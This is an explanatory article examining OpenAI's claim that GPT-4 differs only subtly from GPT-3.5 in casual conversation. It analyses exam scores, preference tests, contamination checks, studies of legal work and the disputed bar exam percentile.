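# OpenAI's statement that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ only subtly in casual conversation

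## March 2023: what OpenAI said and what it had measured

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models from the US company OpenAI. The GPT-3.5 family powered the chatbot ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. When OpenAI announced the successor, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, it cautioned that people might notice little difference between the two in ordinary chat. People often quote that caution without the next sentence, which was about harder tasks.

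A large language model begins as a predictor of text. As a Scientific American podcast explained, researchers train a neural network on a great deal of writing, the network learns which words generally follow which, and people then test the output and adjust the model. For OpenAI's chat models, much of that adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, OpenAI trains a separate model to predict those rankings, and the predictions serve as the reward when OpenAI trains the chat model further. The chat model then tends to give answers people rate highly.

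### The sentence and the one after it

The capabilities section of *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch announcement, begins, "In a casual conversation, the distinction between GPT-3 ..." OpenAI wrote that the difference "comes out when the complexity of the task reaches a sufficient threshold". Above that threshold, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 is more reliable and creative than GPT-3.5 and can follow "much more nuanced instructions".

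The claim is modest, because "can be subtle" allows for casual conversations in which the difference is obvious. It is also imprecise, because OpenAI did not define "casual" or "complexity" or say where the threshold lay.

The announcement then says that OpenAI tested both models on benchmarks to understand the difference between them. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the ones OpenAI used included simulated versions of exams written for people. OpenAI reported many of the exam results as percentiles. A percentile is the share of a stated group of test takers who score below a given result, so the same score can have a different percentile in a different group.

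OpenAI therefore used the exams as evidence for the sentence about complexity, and it offered no measurement of casual conversation alongside them. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the longer document behind the announcement, does not contain the casual-conversation sentence or any other statement about where OpenAI expected the two models to look alike. In it, OpenAI wrote that a main goal of such models is to handle language "particularly in more complex and nuanced scenarios", and that it used the exams to test GPT-4 in such scenarios.

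OpenAI did not say why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would seem alike in casual conversation. Its announcement said that a model's capabilities seem to come mainly from the initial training on text, while RLHF steers how the model responds. In the technical report, RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of the exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI put both models through RLHF, and it described the familiar ChatGPT personality as having a "fixed verbosity, tone, and style". One possible explanation, inferred from these statements and not tested by OpenAI, is that casual conversation mostly exposes tone and style, while calculus problems mostly expose what a model learned before RLHF. The two models could then sound much the same but differ widely in their ability at calculus.

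Another reason the difference is subtle in casual conversation is that a short chat never gets near either system's word limit. GPT-4 could take in and produce up to 25,000 words, compared with about 3,000 for ChatGPT, according to The Conversation.

### The exam results

OpenAI tested the models on recent public exams or practice exams it had bought. It did no training specifically for the exams, though a minority of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. For multiple-choice questions, it showed the model a few worked examples and had it write an explanation before choosing a letter. For written questions, it used a single answer per question. One or two contractors with relevant experience graded the formal essays. The version of GPT-3.5 it tested was a standard ChatGPT snapshot, so the comparison is fair for people who knew the older model from chatting with it.

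GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in 26 of the results table's 34 rows, the same in seven and lower in one. The selection below includes all seven ties and the row where GPT-4 scored lower. US high-school students take AP (Advanced Placement) exams in college-level subjects, and examiners mark them from 1 to 5.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), for US lawyers | 213 / 400 (~10th) | 298 / 400 (~90th) |
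| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP Macroeconomics | 2 (33rd–48th) | 5 (84th–100th) |
| USA Biolympiad semifinal, 2020 | 43 / 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 / 150 (99th–100th) |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 670 / 800 (~87th) | 710 / 800 (~93rd) |
| AP Art History | 5 (86th–100th) | 5 (86th–100th) |
| AP Environmental Science | 5 (91st–100th) | 5 (91st–100th) |
| AP Psychology | 5 (83rd–100th) | 5 (83rd–100th) |
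| AP World History | 4 (65th–87th) | 4 (65th–87th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 (~54th) | 4 / 6 (~54th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 / 150 (10th–19th) | 30 / 150 (6th–12th) |

GPT-4 scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on some exams, including the bar exam, where it gained 85 points, and calculus, where it earned the second-highest possible mark, up from GPT-3.5's lowest possible mark.

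The ties mean different things. In Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, both models got a 5, the highest mark, so the scores can't show whether GPT-4 was much better or no better. On the two English exams, both models got a 2, so GPT-4 could have scored up to three marks higher but did not gain even one. The models also tied on World History and GRE Writing, where there was some room above their scores, but less than on the English exams.

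The ties on the English exams and GRE Writing are not enough to show that the models were equally good with words. GPT-4 did clearly better on GRE Verbal, scoring 169 out of 170 to GPT-3.5's 154. GRE Writing consisted of two essays, the AP English exams had three written questions each, and OpenAI took one answer per question. On a scale with five or six steps, a modest improvement could easily leave the score unchanged.

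The reversal on the AMC 10 matters even less. The contest has 25 questions worth six points each, so GPT-3.5's 36 is one correct answer more than GPT-4's 30. With five options per question, blind guessing would earn about 30 points, so neither model could really do this test. The reversal also disappeared when OpenAI withheld the images from GPT-4, which then scored 36. This comparison is fairer because GPT-3.5 could not process images. Without images, GPT-4 also drops to a tie with GPT-3.5 in AP Microeconomics and AP US History, leaving ten ties, 24 gains and no reversals.

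These results show that GPT-4 was much better at many demanding tasks. If there were a complexity threshold, the gap should also be small on simple tasks and widen as the tasks get harder. Most of the exams differ in subject as well as difficulty, so comparing them is a weak test of this. But the table does include two sets of exams in which the subject stays the same and the level rises.

The sommelier theory exams fit OpenAI's description. GPT-3.5 scored 80%, 58% and 46% on the introductory, certified and advanced levels, and GPT-4 scored 92%, 86% and 77%. The gap grows from 12 percentage points to 28 and then 31. On programming problems from the website LeetCode, the gap shrinks as the problems get harder. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 41 easy problems and GPT-4 solved 31, a gap of 46 points. On the 80 medium problems, GPT-3.5 solved 8 and GPT-4 solved 21, a gap of 16 points. On the 45 hard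 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4 solved 3, a gap of about 7 points.

A simple reading of both ladders is that the two models' scores bunch near the top when a task is easy for both and near the bottom when it is too hard for both. The gap is widest in the middle, on tasks that GPT-4 could do and GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't. OpenAI's two sentences describe the gap widening as tasks get harder, but not its narrowing when tasks become too hard for both models. Difficulty is only a stand-in for complexity here, since an advanced wine exam may require knowledge of more obscure facts without requiring more reasoning.

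The older benchmarks, which researchers built for language models, are a little closer to everyday matters. GPT-4 led by about 10 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about ordinary events (95.3% against 85.5%), and by about 6 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to (87.5% against 81.6%). It led by about 35 points on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (92.0% against 57.1%), although OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice material in GPT-4's training. This pattern roughly fits the announcement, but choosing the most likely ending for a description of an everyday scene is still very different from casual conversation.

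### The blind preference test

One of OpenAI's measurements did compare the models on the kind of thing people type into a chatbot, using 5,214 prompts that users had sent through ChatGPT or OpenAI's interface for software developers. Human labelers saw one answer from each model to each prompt, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They judged whether a response was what the user would have wanted, and they preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts.

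The system card, the safety document that OpenAI appended to the technical report, includes a second figure. The labelers preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the later chat version of GPT-3.5, on 61.1% of the prompts. So the improvement looks a good deal smaller against GPT-3.5 Turbo than against the earlier model, but the main text includes only the larger figure.

With 5,214 independent judgments, the margin of error on GPT-4's 61.1% is about 1.3 percentage points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain its lead. In a footnote to the main report, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered out sensitive material, overly common prompts, and short prompts such as "Hello, ChatGPT!" The matching footnote in the system card gives the same number of prompts but mentions only the removal of personal information. If the main report's description is right, the filter would have removed a lot of casual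 talk, and the test underrepresents the conversations in which OpenAI said the difference could be subtle.

Even in an unfiltered sample, very different patterns can produce the same overall percentage. For example, if GPT-4 were slightly better at everything and won 61.1% of the time on every kind of prompt, from greetings to tax questions, the total would be 61.1% without any threshold.

Now suppose that on 72% of prompts there is no difference at all, so that each model wins half the time, and that on the other 28% GPT-4 wins nine times out of ten. The total is

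0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.36 + 0.252 = 0.612,

which is the published figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. This is a world with a sharp threshold, and the overall result looks the same. (The 70.2% against the older GPT-3.5 works too, with no difference on about half of the prompts.)

The arithmetic also doesn't show which prompts make up the 28%. They could be the complex ones, as OpenAI's account requires, or just as well the jokes and birthday poems. Testing the threshold claim would require sorting the prompts by complexity and comparing each group's win rate. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI sorted coding problems into six levels of difficulty to check its forecasts of GPT-4's performance, but it published only the totals for the 5,214 prompts.

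### What the press and the first users made of it

Several outlets repeated the line on launch day or soon after, and most of them shortened it slightly. Fortune's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported that OpenAI had described the distinction as subtle in casual conversation, then quoted the sentence about complexity in full. The Verge's report, excerpted in *OpenAI Announces GPT-4* on the news site Slashdot, also described the distinction as "subtle" and went on to the clearer differences. A launch-week explainer excerpted on eduk8.me repeated the caution about casual conversation but left out the complexity threshold, and moved on to images and creative work. All three dropped the words "can be", which turned a possibility into a general rule. TechHQ's *Now that GPT-4 is here, what sets it apart from OpenAI’s GPT-3.5?* kept those words and quoted OpenAI's next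 sentence.

Other coverage made the difference sound much larger than "subtle". Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, led on reasoning and exam scores for Semafor. In PC Magazine, Humphries (2023), in *GPT-4 Offers Human-Level Performance, Hallucinations, and Better Bing Results*, wrote that GPT-4 "blows GPT-3.5 out of the water". These pieces don't really contradict OpenAI's caution, since exams and reasoning are above its threshold. OpenAI also used a task above that threshold in its launch demonstration, where it asked both models to write the same summary under a constraint that applied to every word, as WHYY's *What can ChatGPT maker’s new AI model GPT-4 do?* described. People rarely make that request in casual conversation, and it is a good way to bring out a difference in following instructions.

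The statistician Marcel Scharth took a fairly cautious view. In *Evolution not revolution*, which also ran in The Conversation, Scharth (2023) argued that one could call GPT-4 an incremental improvement in many practical situations. He cited the 61% preference figure and the exams that showed no improvement, including English language and art history. The preference figure reasonably supports his view, but the art history result is weak evidence because GPT-3.5 already had the top mark.

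The day after GPT-4 launched, Mashable (2023) published a side-by-side trial of it and the model behind ChatGPT, which Mashable called GPT-3. Kowatek's full repost, *GPT-4 vs GPT-3 side-by-side tests show mostly subtle improvement*, includes the individual questions. GPT-4 gave a shorter, more careful list of bridges between countries at war, with fewer made-up entries. It was better at recognizing that a question about what French children watch is not a request for French children's films, and it recognized the hint in a request for a limerick about a real estate king from Queens. Its sonnet about Comic-Con was less painful to read. GPT-4 did worse than the older model on a trick question about bands whose members have all died, and both mostly failed on the Black origins of rock and roll.

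The reviewer concluded that the exam results suggested a night-and-day difference, while the difference in use was "more like twilight versus dusk". This is the closest thing to independent support for OpenAI's statement from the week of the launch, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one person who asked about six questions without blinding. Several were also trick questions, which are harder than casual conversation. If the difference was subtle even there, either the models only differ clearly on tasks more complex than a tricky trivia question, or the reviewer was judging the answers by how satisfying they were, and neither model's were very satisfying.

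Guzman quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-4 "still seems more impressive on first use" than after longer use. Altman was talking about GPT-4's flaws rather than its lead over GPT-3.5, but his remark is another reason to distrust a quick trial.

Bing's chatbot is a difficult case for OpenAI's statement. Microsoft opened the chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers in February 2023 without saying that it ran on GPT-4, and confirmed this only when OpenAI announced the model. BGR reported the news in *OpenAI announces GPT-4, which was powering Bing the whole time* (2023). According to The Conversation, some commentators had already guessed because they had noticed that Bing's chatbot was more powerful than ChatGPT. They found the difference by using the two products, without having seen exam scores.

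This rules out the strongest reading of OpenAI's sentence, that nobody could tell the models apart by talking to them. It is weaker evidence against what OpenAI wrote, which was only about casual conversation. Professional commentators tend to push chatbots hard, and many of the Bing conversations that drew attention were long and strange rather than casual. Bing also differed from ChatGPT in more than its model. It behaved far more erratically, which Scharth linked to lighter fine-tuning with human feedback. It could also search the web, so someone who found its answers better informed may have been noticing the effect of search.

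## Spring 2023: objections to testing language models on human exams

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-4 outperforms GPT-3.5 on complex tasks came largely from exams, so its strength depends on how well exams test language models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that exams test them poorly. They raised two objections in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The first is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The second is a lack of construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure the ability people take it to measure, at least for the kind of test taker being tested.

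### Contamination

A model that has trained on a question and its answer may be able to repeat the answer without being able to solve similar questions. OpenAI checked the exams for this in four steps:

1. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. It picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter than that.
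3. It counted the question as contaminated if any of the three stretches appeared in the training data.
4. It dropped the contaminated questions, worked out a new score from the rest, and reported whichever score was lower.

Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words. The check reliably finds exact copies, because every stretch of a copied question will match. But changing a single character prevents a match in every stretch that contains it. If someone rewords a question so that only a tenth of the possible stretches still match, the chance that at least one of three random picks matches is about 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, so the check misses the question nearly three times out of four. If the rewording changes every run of ten words, the check always misses the question.

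Narayanan and Kapoor called the method brittle for this reason, and OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in wording could cause misses. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested measuring how close two questions are in meaning, though they admitted there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar. OpenAI's check can also raise false alarms because it ignored the answers, so a match doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen the solution.

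The clearest evidence that GPT-4 had memorized test questions came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He, a software engineer, pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, GPT-4 gave a link to the contest it came from. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

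*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) covered far more problems, 6,738 from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as GPT-4. For both models, the relationship between the pass rate and a problem's presence on the code-sharing site GitHub changed significantly at the cutoff. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, neither model solved any problem from after the cutoff. Memorization is the more natural explanation for a change at that date, though some unmeasured change in the problems over time could have contributed.

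None of this affects OpenAI's own Codeforces result, because OpenAI used recent contests, on which GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile. The Codeforces evidence shows that GPT-4 could memorize problems, but not that memorization raised its exam scores. The best available evidence on whether it did is OpenAI's contamination tables, which compare GPT-4's accuracy on questions the check found in the training data ("seen") with its accuracy on the rest ("unseen").

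| Multiple-choice questions | Share seen | Correct, seen | Correct, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, the US law school entrance test (100) | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative (40) | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (1,080) | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| AP English Literature (55) | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| AP English Language (45) | 53% | 58.3% | 47.6% |

If memorization were raising the scores, GPT-4 should do better on the seen questions, but on the LSAT it did much worse on them. It scored 163 overall, and OpenAI estimated that it would have scored 169 on the unseen questions alone. GPT-4 did do better on the seen questions in the two AP English exams, but only ten of the literature questions were unseen, so that comparison is very noisy.

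The medical questions are the most informative because there are so many of them. GPT-4 was about two points less accurate on the 200 seen questions than on the 880 unseen ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a memorization advantage of more than about five points is unlikely.

The three most contaminated exams were GRE Writing (100%), AP English Literature (92%) and AP English Language (79%). GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 on all three. Having seen an essay prompt does not help much in writing a good essay.

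OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. That is a fair conclusion about exact copies, but it may not hold for close copies, because the check counts a reworded question as unseen. If GPT-4 had trained on reworded versions of many "unseen" questions, its scores on both the seen and "unseen" questions would be too high, and comparing the two scores would not reveal the problem.

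OpenAI reported 0% contamination for the bar exam, and Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as a likely exception. They inferred that the exam was new because OpenAI had worked on it with the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center, but the questions already existed. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test used official multiple-choice questions from past exams and written questions from July 2022. The written questions date from ten months after the cutoff, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on them. For the multiple-choice half, the case against contamination depends on OpenAI's check, which Katz and colleagues say covered every question.

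Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, a law article about language models in legal practice, wrote that the documentation is "silent" on whether OpenAI ran such a check for the bar exam. This is wrong, because the bar exam has its own row in both of OpenAI's contamination tables. Mik cited OpenAI's remark about checking traditional benchmarks, but the exam results are in an appendix. The bar exam row is sloppy, though, as it gives the number of questions as 400, which is the exam's total number of points. Katz and colleagues counted 208 questions. Mik's complaint that OpenAI had released no details of its training data is still valid, because nobody outside the company can repeat the check without them.

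### Construct validity

Even a perfect check for copied questions would leave a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like the things lawyers do at work. Practice on one set of exam questions could therefore raise a model's score on another set without making it much more useful to a lawyer. They credited the general point, that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots, to the linguist Emily Bender. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

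1. An exam covers a small part of what a job requires. It is useful because people who can answer the questions usually have other abilities that the job requires.
2. This holds for people because they can study only a limited number of examples. They have to reason their way through new questions, and they use the same reasoning at work.
3. A language model has trained on so much text that it has seen something close to almost any exam question. It can get the right answer with much shallower reasoning.
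4. Some professional work has few close precedents, such as working out the legal consequences of a new technology or a new court ruling. Shallow reasoning is likely to fail there.
5. So a high exam score is much weaker evidence of professional ability in a model than in a person.

On this argument, GPT-4 might have been an excellent lawyer, but the exam couldn't show it. The argument depends on the claim about shallow reasoning, which Narayanan and Kapoor inferred mostly from the size of the training data. Their one example came from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who changed some details of a business school exam question in a way that wouldn't fool a person. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got the changed question wrong. But a reader who tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 commented under the post that it answered correctly every time. This is only one question, but it suggests that reasoning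 depth was one difference between the two models.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that the bar exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little on practical skills. Mik similarly objected that GPT-4 had answered multiple-choice questions about contract law, but nobody had asked it to draft or interpret a contract. These objections apply less to the exam's practical writing tasks, which are worth 80 of the 400 points. In July 2022, those tasks required two legal memos based on complicated scenarios, which is close to something lawyers do.

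The argument weakens comparisons between a model and people more than comparisons between two models. OpenAI made both kinds. It compared GPT-4 with people when it said the model scored around the top 10% of bar exam takers (whether 10% was the right figure is a separate dispute). Its comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 needs weaker assumptions. Both models answered the same questions, and the exam only has to favor them equally, even if it doesn't predict a model's work the way it predicts a person's.

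To see what that requires, suppose that a model's score is its ability plus a bonus from having trained on similar questions. The gap between the two scores is then

(GPT-4's ability − GPT-3.5's ability) + (GPT-4's bonus − GPT-3.5's bonus).

Any gain from having seen exam material in training cancels out of the comparison only if it was equal for both models. OpenAI published contamination results only for GPT-4, so we can't tell whether it was. If GPT-4 trained on more exam material or memorized it better, part of its lead comes from memorization. That is unlikely to explain the whole lead on the bar exam, where Katz and colleagues found GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT in all seven multiple-choice subjects, with 75.7% correct overall against 49.2%.

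Even if both models received equal bonuses, it would still be unclear what "ability" means here. If the exam mostly tests recall, GPT-4's lead shows that it knew more law, whereas OpenAI's claim was about handling complexity. And a correct ranking doesn't show how much better GPT-4 would be at a lawyer's job, because nobody knows how 85 extra points on the bar exam translate into job performance.

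### Measuring real work

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals who use AI to do their jobs. They thought contests between a professional and a bot were misguided, because the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals was "far-fetched". They also preferred qualitative studies to quantitative ones at that stage, because the tools were so new that people didn't yet know what to measure.

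In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. About 60 students did four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. GPT-4 made them much faster, but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. You'd expect this result if the bar exam overstated GPT-4's usefulness to lawyers, but it isn't proof, because the trial measured students working with GPT-4 and not GPT-4 alone.

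A larger trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that plans its response before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students did six tasks each, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint. Each did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in a random arrangement.

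This time the quality improved too. Citing an earlier draft of the study, LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reported quality gains of about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI on four of the six tasks. Neither tool improved the students' work on a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 made-up facts or sources, compared with 3 for Vincent AI. In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues reported productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks.

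*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewed debt collection judgments significantly faster and more accurately with a custom AI tool. In a trial described in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, students used AI to revise their own legal memos. The revisions often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

These trials are much closer to legal work than a bar exam is, but the two with GPT-4, o1-preview and Vincent AI had no group using GPT-3.5. Those two therefore can't show whether GPT-4's large lead over GPT-3.5 on the exam would have carried over to legal work.

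*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents directly with professionals, an approach that Narayanan and Kapoor called misguided. Its 240 projects are mostly paid work that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

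This design largely addresses both objections. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination, and the test consists of actual jobs, so we don't have to assume that exam performance predicts job performance. The test still leaves out a lot of professional work, because they excluded projects that require interaction with other people. A high automation rate would therefore be little evidence that a model could do the parts of a lawyer's job that involve clients or courts.

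When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may be due to better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports. AI replacing professionals looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2023, at least for self-contained projects like these.

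The index came too late to cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it shows how much two successive models can differ on complex work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, less than half the score of its successor, Fable 5.2.

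## 2023 to 2024: the bar exam percentile recalculated

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, and this drew more attention than any of its other exam results. Eric Martínez, an MIT doctoral student with a Harvard law degree, argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this figure holds only against February test takers, most of whom had already failed the exam. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers.

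### How GPT-4 took the exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the UBE, which takes 12 hours over two days.

| Part | Tasks | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

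Each state sets its own pass mark. The marks range from 260 to 273, and 270 is the most common. There is generally no minimum for any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

OpenAI relied on Katz and colleagues, two law professors and two Casetext employees, to run the exam. For the multiple-choice part, they told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices. They used two prompts, one of which asked for a justification, at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 18 attempts. GPT-4's average score of 75.7% converts to 157 points out of 200.

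For the written parts, the models got one subquestion at a time, because both GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote more detailed answers that way. People get the whole question at once, so this may have helped the models slightly. Two coauthors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, then compared the answers with good answers by real candidates and agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the practical tasks.

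The points they reported match a simple proportion:

4.2 / 6 × 120 = 84 for the essays, and 4.2 / 6 × 80 = 56 for the practical tasks

Adding this to the 157 for multiple choice gives 297. Real examiners instead rescale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores. The simpler conversion is reasonable near the pass mark, since a 4 out of 6, which most states treat as a pass, becomes 133 out of 200, close to 135, which is half of a 270 pass mark. How well it works for higher marks is less certain.

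OpenAI reported 298 rather than 297. In a footnote to their March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues explained that 297 uses GPT-4's average multiple-choice score, and that its best prompt and settings would bring the total to "298 or higher". OpenAI's figure therefore probably reflects the best run. One point hardly matters here, but using the best run instead of the average can make a larger difference. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reported 50.3% for GPT-3.5 on an earlier practice exam with the best prompt and settings, when its averages were between 42% and 46%.

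### Where the top 10% came from

The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the UBE, and states mostly release only pass rates. In its technical report, OpenAI cited official score distributions for many of its other percentiles, but Martínez went through those citations and found nothing about the UBE.

The "~10th" and "~90th" percentiles in OpenAI's results table most likely come from another footnote in the March 2023 draft. Katz and colleagues wrote there that they had used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", which they did not name. They said the chart would put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 "approaching the 90th percentile".

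Reuters, in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), identified the researchers' benchmark as the February 2019 exam in Illinois. On the chart for that exam, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so 298 is at about the 89th. Illinois didn't adopt the UBE until July 2019, so the chart covers the state's own earlier exam, which was similar but not identical to the UBE.

The bigger problem is that February candidates score lower than July candidates. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

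### Percentiles for four groups

Martínez took the reported scores as given and compared them with four groups. The two Illinois rows come from the state's charts, and he estimated the other two from national data.

| Compared with | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, written half | GPT-3.5, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th | ~2nd |
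| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0th |

In every comparison, GPT-4 did much worse on the written half of the exam than on the multiple choice. Even against the February group, its written score was far below the top 10%.

The estimate for first-time takers starts from their average multiple-choice score, which the NCBE gives as 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to match, Martínez assumed the same average there, for a total of 287.6. He also needed the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. He worked it out from New York's pass mark and its pass rate for first-time takers, using

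σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations from the average at which the observed share of people fail. His percentile table implies a standard deviation of about 34.6. GPT-4's 298 is then

(298 − 287.6) / 34.6 = 0.30

standard deviations above average. On a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, 61.8% of people score below that, which gives the 62nd percentile.

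To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270. On the same curve, 30.5% of first-time takers are below 270 and 69.5% are above it. The share of those who passed with a lower score than GPT-4's is

(0.618 − 0.305) / 0.695 = 0.45

or the 45th percentile. The paper's abstract has the 48th instead, and many articles repeated that number. In Martínez's own percentile table, the 48th belongs to a score of 300, so 45th is the better figure for 298.

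For these estimates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, that first-time takers' scores on each half are as spread out as those of all July takers, and that a New York pass rate can be combined with a national average. The result for first-time takers changes little with the spread, because 298 is close to the average. GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile if the standard deviation were 30 and at the 60th if it were 40. Among people who passed, the difference would be larger, with GPT-4 at the 49th and 41st percentiles respectively. In the first version of the paper, Martínez (2023) estimated the spread from Illinois data and got about the 63rd percentile for first-time takers.

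The 15th percentile for the written half also assumes that everyone with a written score below 135 failed the whole exam, although some of them would have passed thanks to a good multiple-choice score. Martínez acknowledged that this was implausible, but it probably makes little difference to the result. If the correlation between the two halves were 0.7, for example, the same bell-curve model would put GPT-4's written work at about the 19th percentile of those who passed.

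The right comparison group depends on the claim. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez told a New York State Bar Association course that first-time takers are the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers. OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", so 62nd or 68th is a fairer replacement for 90th than 45th, which was bound to be lower because it excludes everyone who failed.

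Martínez also pointed out that candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark. He compared them to someone who needs to run a seven-minute mile for a military fitness test and has little reason to train for a faster one. If he is right, even the corrected percentiles may overstate GPT-4's ability relative to people's, since people could score higher if it mattered to them.

### Checking the score itself

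Because the percentile depends on the score, Martínez also tried to reproduce GPT-4's score of 298. He repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times, with five runs for each combination of the two original prompts and five temperatures. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study, and temperature made no significant difference. This is strong evidence that the original multiple-choice score wasn't due to luck.

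The prompt had a larger effect when Martínez tested a wider range of prompts. GPT-4 averaged 70.9% when given only "Please answer the following question" and the question itself. It averaged 79.5% with the best settings from his replication and several example questions with explained answers. Those results convert to about 150 and 164 points. If the written score stays at 140, the totals are 290 and 304, which fall at about the 53rd and 68th percentiles of first-time takers on the bell curve above.

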